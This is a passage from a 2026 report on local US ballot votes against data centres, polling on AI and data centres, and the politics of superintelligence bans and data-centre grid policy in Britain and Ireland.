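Some outlets gave the total as 45 because they used the list in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud started from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from other sources, including county election offices and local news. On election night, *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the restrictive side had won 33 of the 45, led in six and lost one, with no results yet for the other five. The restrictive side's only defeat was the same measure on both lists.

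### Trenton, Ohio

Two projects were at stake in Trenton, a city in the south-west of the state. The property company Prologis was already building a data centre there, and the city planned to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project. Voters approved a 25 MW limit on new data centres by 80% to 20%, as Knobel reported in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (2026).

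The vote blocked the annexation, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). Amazon could still ask whichever authority governs the land now for permission to build.

The effect on Prologis is harder to predict. Shakur (2026) reported in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton* that the question was back before city leaders two days after the vote. American courts generally protect a developer who obtained permits and started building before the rules changed. The measure limits "new" data centres, so Prologis can argue that its site is not new, while supporters of the measure can argue that an unfinished building is not yet a data centre.

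### Piqua, Ohio

Piqua has 20,000 people and is in a solidly Republican county north of Dayton. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre there that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is 56 times Trenton's limit and about as much as a million American homes use.

Piqua's city commission approved the project in November 2025. A year later, residents voted two to one to prohibit data centres within the city limits and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor. Ali (2026) describes both results as overwhelming in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*. The county is heavily Republican, so a majority that large almost certainly included many Trump voters.

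The ban may have come too late to stop Meta, which already had the city's approval. The recalls could matter more elsewhere, because they show other local politicians that they could lose their jobs over a data centre. Ohio's councils were already cautious. The 125 moratoriums reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) far outnumber the 18 Ohio communities that voted in November.

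### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of about 940 residents ten miles from Fargo, voted 325 to 105 against a measure to tighten the review of large projects. Political Wire's headline, *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), presented the town as the exception to the national pattern.

The headline overstates what Harwood voted for. In September 2025 the city council had rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data centre by the Texas company Applied Digital, and the measure would not have affected that project. According to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, it would have required four things of large projects in future:

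- an independent professional review of the technical information
- more information for the public
- at least one public hearing
- written findings, backed by "substantial" evidence, before the city could give approval.

Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because it would have applied to other businesses too and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size". Mike Swartz, who campaigned for it, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. The measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it for the scale of their defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

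A resident who disliked data centres could have accepted the mayor's argument about cost, particularly because the local project was already settled. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Harwood's residents would have welcomed Applied Digital if anyone had asked them. Mandan, another town in North Dakota, was due to vote in December on an outright ban, which would be a clearer test.

### What the results oblige anyone to do

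Nine of the 41 measures, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory, so officials do not have to follow them. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium. The three local moratoriums there last only six months, but they give towns time to write permanent rules.

At least five of the successful restrictions leave room for data centres. Two measures in Adams County, Ohio, require suitable zoning before anyone can build. Perry, also in Ohio, requires a financial guarantee. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on projects costing over $450 million at a former General Motors site, where a developer has proposed an 800 MW data centre campus for about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. Someone only moderately in favour of data centres could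 have voted for any of these measures.

Courts may also overturn a result. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that business groups sued a city over an earlier referendum, warning of a "dangerous precedent". The judge let the vote go ahead but said the result could be invalid if the measure passed.

### What opponents object to

Opponents' reasons are mostly local. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that activists cite energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. In Harwood, residents also worried about traffic and their town's character. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, says people almost always raised utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Mahoney also reports the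 complaint that companies tend to put polluting sites in communities of colour.

Electricity bills cannot fully explain the votes. Outside Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas power station that would sell electricity directly to a neighbouring data centre. This should reduce pressure on the grid and therefore on other people's bills, yet the city voted for a ban. Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer who lives about ten miles away and runs the campaign group Farm Action, took up the issue because of data centres' effect on farmland. Distrust of officials also played a part. After the vote, Conserve Ohio told politicians to stop "the self-dealing, corporate fealty, and greed".

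AI itself appears less often, and mainly as an economic concern. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI development beside energy bills and land use. None of the campaigns in these reports argued that AI could cause human extinction. The measures set limits in megawatts, acres, gallons and dollars, so a 25 MW limit applies whether a site stores films or trains a superintelligence. Sanders's national moratorium, by contrast, targets AI and ends only when Congress has passed AI safety laws.

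The local campaigns also had a legal reason to leave AI out. A town can control land use and noise but has no authority over what an AI company trains its models to do, so a measure that mentioned extinction would have been easier to challenge in court. Some voters may have feared extinction from AI and supported a limit on megawatts because it was the only measure available, though the TrueDot poll suggests that few did.

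### Tax revenue and construction work

Supporters say data centres bring economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base (Scott, 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). The tax argument is strongest in small places. If a city of 20,000 taxed a $1 billion data centre at 1% of its value a year, it would collect $10 million, or $500 per resident, and the data centre itself would add no pupils to local schools. Construction would also provide work, often for several years.

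Opponents reply that towns give up much of the money to attract the company. If the city in this example waived three-quarters of the tax, it would collect only $125 per resident. Opponents also point out that most of the jobs end when construction does, as they will in Lebanon, Indiana.

More than 87% of Perry's voters supported requiring data centres that receive tax incentives to take out a bond, which works like an insurance policy and covers any promised local tax revenue that does not arrive. A measure like this lets a town accept the argument about tax without trusting the developer. A company confident in its own forecasts should find a bond much easier to accept than a ban.

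Tax revenue cannot resolve every objection, though. Residents who mind the noise or the loss of farmland would still be affected even if the company paid in full, and the people who gain most from the revenue may live in another part of town.

### How the votes compare with polls

In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area. The Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. Other polls worded the question differently. In one cited by Fortune (2025), 44% said they would welcome a data centre nearby. In another, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and cited by Whalen, only 11% said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

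| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Fortune | September 2025 | I would welcome a data centre nearby | 44% |
| UMass Amherst | 2026 | I would support an AI data centre in my community | 11% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | I oppose an AI data centre in my community | 65% |
| Gallup | May 2026 | I oppose an AI data centre in my area | About 70% |
| Bowling Green State University | October 2026 | Ohio should temporarily ban new data centres | 71% |
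| NBC exit poll | 3 November 2026 | I would oppose a new data centre in my community | 76% |

The drop from 44% to 11% exaggerates any change in opinion. The first poll did not specify AI, and someone who would not "support" a data centre may have no view. Opposition seems to have grown a little between March and November, but the exit poll covered only people who voted, and each figure comes from a different pollster.

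Opposition to data centres is common in both parties. In Wisconsin, 62% of Republicans, 69% of independents and 77% of Democrats thought data centres cost more than they were worth, according to *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, a newsletter from the lobbying firm MultiState. The national Annenberg survey also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. A Republican mayor who approves one therefore risks losing Republican voters as well as Democrats.

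The local results were close to these polls. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data centres, almost exactly the exit poll's figure. The share was about 80% in Trenton and Wilmington, 87% in Perry and two-thirds in Piqua.

### Why 40 out of 41 does not measure national opinion

Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 local data-centre measures then planned or already decided for the year. Local governments had referred the other seven to voters. In many Ohio communities, Conserve Ohio helped draft the wording.

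Whether a town holds a vote depends heavily on how well campaigners organise. In Janesville they needed 3,915 signatures and the clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative*. With 13 fewer, Janesville would not have been among the 41 votes. Residents who are content with their data centre have no reason to start a petition. Virginia and Texas, which have two of the country's largest data centre industries, held none of the 41 votes.

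The count also hides the size of each majority, since a town that votes 51% to 49% counts the same as one that votes nine to one. A rough calculation shows how little it reveals about the level of opposition. Suppose that opposition averages 71% across all American towns and that the standard deviation, a measure of how much towns differ from one another, is 10 points. A town where only half of people were opposed would then be

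(71 − 50) / 10 = 2.1 standard deviations below the average.

If towns follow the usual bell curve, about 2% of them fall below that point, so a random group of 41 would include fewer than one on average. Random selection would then produce roughly forty victories. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead, about 15% of towns would favour data centres, and a random group of 41 would include around six of them. The actual group included at most one, so petitions would have filtered out most of the towns that favour data centres.

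Nobody has measured how much towns differ, so the votes can't show which case is closer to the truth. The polls suggest that most places would probably vote against a data centre, but they are also consistent with a sizeable minority of places accepting one, and that minority matters more than the average to a company choosing a site.

Six local votes earlier in 2026 also went against data centres. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. These results have the same weakness as November's, because these places also voted only after a local dispute over data centres.

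Conserve Ohio's amendment would be a better test, because people across the state could vote on it, including those in places with no data centre and no campaign against one. But the group must first collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which would now mean roughly 450,000. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that November's record turnout has made this harder.

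## Britain and Ireland: the same worries under other party systems

British people are roughly as worried about AI as Americans are, but the issue has entered politics differently. In Britain, a campaign against superintelligence has recruited members of parliament from most parties and has little to do with data centres. In Ireland, politicians were arguing about data centres a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their reasons had nothing to do with human extinction.

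### What British polls have found

In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned. The 75% figure is close to the 73% that Quinnipiac found among Americans the following September, and the wording was just as loose, since a threat to humanity need not kill everyone. The British poll was taken nine months before the September warnings, so they cannot explain its high figure.

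YouGov used a more definite wording on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), it asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Like other questions about possibility, this does not measure how likely people think extinction is. Opinion was becoming more pessimistic by then, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after that week's warnings.

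The most detailed British polling on superintelligence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban it. Its *2025 Poll Results* describes an online survey that YouGov conducted for the group.

| Poll | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, 18–19 October 2023 | – | Public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging | 60% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
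| The same | The same | Prohibit AI that could improve itself recursively | 63% |
| The same | The same | Require a licence for AI development | 71% |
| The same | The same | Set up a safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Two samples of about 1,200 to 1,300 adults | Concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% |

In ControlAI's survey, 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, 27 points fewer than supported a safety regime. Americans also preferred safety standards to a ban. ControlAI chose the survey's topics and has an interest in high figures, and people's tendency to agree with survey proposals may have inflated support for milder measures such as licensing. A ban is less obviously harmless, so the support for it is probably more informative.

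There is much less evidence about differences between parties. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that opinion did not divide along party lines. That finding is a poor guide to 2026, because American liberals and conservatives were also close together in 2023 and then moved 17 points apart.

Economic questions do divide British voters. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?* asked about a tax on work done by AI, which 47% supported and 20% opposed. Among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, support was between 55% and 58%. Conservatives favoured the tax by 38% to 27%, and supporters of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, were split 34% to 31%. Someone can oppose a new tax and still fear superintelligence, so these figures are weak evidence of views on extinction risk.

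As in America, jobs are a more common worry than the end of humanity. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. AI was not among the top three concerns when the ONS, the national statistics office, asked in June 2026 about the important issues facing the country. People could name several issues, and 88% named the cost of living, 78% the health service and 70% the economy.

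### The statement on superintelligence

In September 2024 ControlAI began briefing British politicians and asking each to sign a short statement. Its staff wrote in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that they wanted to build "common knowledge" of the extinction risk. Politicians who privately take the risk seriously may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of signatories shows them that others agree.

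In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk a global priority. They distinguish specialised AI, which they credit with helping science, growth and public services, from superintelligent systems, which they say "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto.

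The statement does not ask for a ban, which makes it easier to support than the bill ControlAI later promoted. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the group reported 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. The paper also reports that two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill followed the campaign.

The total includes more than members of the House of Commons. About 120 names appeared on ControlAI's site in May, of whom 44 were MPs, 44 sat in the unelected House of Lords, and 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI does not label them by party, but they can be sorted by the party for which each MP was elected in 2024:

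| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The statement had cross-party support, but members of small parties signed at much higher rates than members of large ones. Labour's share is low partly because ministers cannot sign a statement that criticises their own government. That does not explain the low shares among the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, though both were better represented in the Lords. The Conservative peers who signed included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

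An MP can also add a signature without voting for anything, offending a donor or raising the subject at an election. The list is therefore weak evidence of what British politicians would give up to prevent extinction, though it is good evidence that they are no longer embarrassed to warn of it.

### The bill to ban it

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the signatories, went further on 8 September 2026 and introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered it together with an American bill with the same aim. The first stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent anyone from developing such a system in the United Kingdom. It would also create powers to monitor and control AI development.

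Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that even the creators of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably. In an article for RUSI, a defence research institute, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne compared the danger to that of the first atomic test. Some physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated before the test that this was extremely unlikely. Browne pointed out that AI scientists have made no such calculation. The comparison supports caution, but nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so requiring one could amount to a permanent ban.

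Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. That request matters more than the domestic ban because, although Google DeepMind is based in London, most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American or Chinese and could carry on without Britain.

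The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November. But Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

Milder proposals have more support in the Commons. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Among other gaps, it found no legal power to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous system. One member, Chris Bloore, had signed ControlAI's statement. The committee argued that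 economic growth depends on safety because people will not use AI they do not trust. That argument can appeal to an MP who thinks extinction is far-fetched.

### Growth Zones and the data centre at Iver

While backbenchers worried about superintelligence, ministers were trying to get data centres built. In January 2025 the Labour government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where developers would get planning decisions and grid access faster. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. In November 2025 ministers promised cheaper electricity to data centres in some northern zones, where wind farms often produce more power than the lines to the south can carry.

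In England, a minister can overrule a council that refuses a data centre. This happened in Iver, a Buckinghamshire village where a developer wanted to build a large data centre on a former landfill site in the green belt, the protected land around London. The council refused permission, but in July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, granted it. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, took the government to court over the environmental effects, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it had made an error and that the permission should be quashed.

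Opponents won at Iver, at least for a time, through a legal challenge rather than an election. The concession concerned how ministers had handled the environmental assessment, so they could still approve the same project after a proper one. The case did not concern what the computers would be used for.

The campaign against superintelligence has mostly avoided such disputes. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads it in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". That would almost certainly require more data centres in Britain. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a Labour peer who warned of superintelligence described themselves as "no Luddite" and congratulated the government on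 a Meta-funded scheme to bring AI experts into public services.

Bernie Sanders, by contrast, treats a halt to data centres as a way to slow AI down. The British campaigners' position is consistent if regulators can tell a dangerous system from a useful one before anyone builds it. If they can't, more computing power for British AI would also make it easier to build the systems the campaigners fear. Individual signatories may still oppose a data centre in their own constituency for the same reasons as anyone else.

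### Did AI move British votes?

*UK Compass*, a survey report on attitudes to AI, reports that Labour has lost between 13 and 24 points in every region since 2024, and that the voters leaving it are more concerned about AI than those staying. It claims that those who no longer trust the state to act go to Reform, while those who still trust it go to the Greens.

The pattern may be real without AI being the cause. People who leave a governing party are usually unhappy about many things, and someone who feels unprotected from crime, rising rents and NHS waiting lists is likely to feel unprotected from AI too. To show that worry about AI changed how people voted, the researchers would need to compare people who were equally dissatisfied with everything else, or follow the same voters over time and check whether they worried about AI before they switched parties.

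Reform is also an odd choice for a voter whose main concern is superintelligence, since none of its MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, while all four Greens elected in 2024 had. Trust in the state is a simpler explanation for the split between the two parties than any policy on AI. A link between anxiety and party choice cannot show that AI or data centres changed any of the results in Scotland, Wales and the many English councils that held elections on 7 May 2026.

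### Ireland and the Dublin grid

Ireland has a far larger data centre industry for its size than Britain or the United States. Data centres used 5% of its metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, roughly five times the American share. Most of them are around Dublin, where American technology companies have their European headquarters and the transmission lines were running out of capacity.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to judge each new application to connect a data centre by whether the site was in a congested part of the grid, whether the data centre could generate its own power on demand, and whether it could cut consumption when supplies were short. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centres in Dublin before 2028. In practice this was a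 moratorium for the Dublin region, introduced without a vote by politicians.

The regulator replaced that approach in December 2025. A new data centre must now have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the power it wants to draw from the grid, and it must make that capacity available to the electricity market. After a six-year transition, it must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable sources in Ireland. The first rule protects other customers from shortages, and the second is meant to limit emissions. The two may conflict, because the easiest way to guarantee power on a still winter evening is to burn gas.

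Irish parties had taken sides well before then. In 2021 the Social Democrats, a centre-left opposition party, put a moratorium on data centres to the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, and the socialist party People Before Profit proposed banning them. The government of Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael and the Greens rejected a moratorium and said in 2022 that it would favour data centres that brought jobs and used renewable power. The Green leader, Eamon Ryan, had to defend this policy as energy minister, which left environmental voters without a clear champion.

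In 2022, South Dublin's councillors voted to rule out new data centres in the county's development plan, but a minister ordered them to reverse the decision. An Ohio town that votes for a ban may face a lawsuit, but no federal cabinet secretary can order it to reverse the ban.

Even so, data centres were not a leading issue in Ireland's general election of November 2024. Housing, the cost of living and health were the top issues in the exit poll. The two main governing parties, which had refused to ban data centres, returned to office with the support of independents.

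### Why the American pattern did not follow

Voters in all three countries worry about AI but put the cost of living or housing first. Britain and Ireland lack an easy way to turn a dispute over a data centre into votes.

| | United States | Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on sites | Mostly towns, counties and states, sometimes by ballot | Councils, but ministers can overrule them | Councils, with appeals to a national planning body |
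| Who pays for the grid | State regulators divide costs among customers | Bills spread most network costs across the country | Customers share network costs, but new data centres must provide backup capacity |
| Campaign money | Super PACs can spend without limit | Legal limits on spending, no paid political advertising on television | Limits on spending and donations, no paid political advertising on television |

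Electricity bills are probably the most important difference from the United States. Voters in the state of Georgia who were angry about Georgia Power could vote out the regulators who set its prices. British and Irish regulators are appointed, and households have known since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 that the price of gas drives their bills. The cost that a data centre adds is hard to see, and no local politician controls it.

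American Democrats could attack data centres and Donald Trump in the same advertisement. In Britain the centre-left party, Labour, is building the data centres, so a Labour candidate who attacked them would be attacking their own party. Angry voters there can also split among several other parties. Irish voters have even more choices because they rank candidates in order of preference, and opponents of data centres have been a small part of a crowded opposition.

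Spending limits prevent an AI company from spending millions in one constituency, as Leading the Future did in Manhattan. They also prevent television advertising on the scale seen in American states such as Ohio, where ads told voters who was to blame for data centres. British campaigners against superintelligence have instead relied on private briefings. These have secured signatures from politicians whose voters never asked for them, and the government can ignore the signatures with little risk of losing votes.
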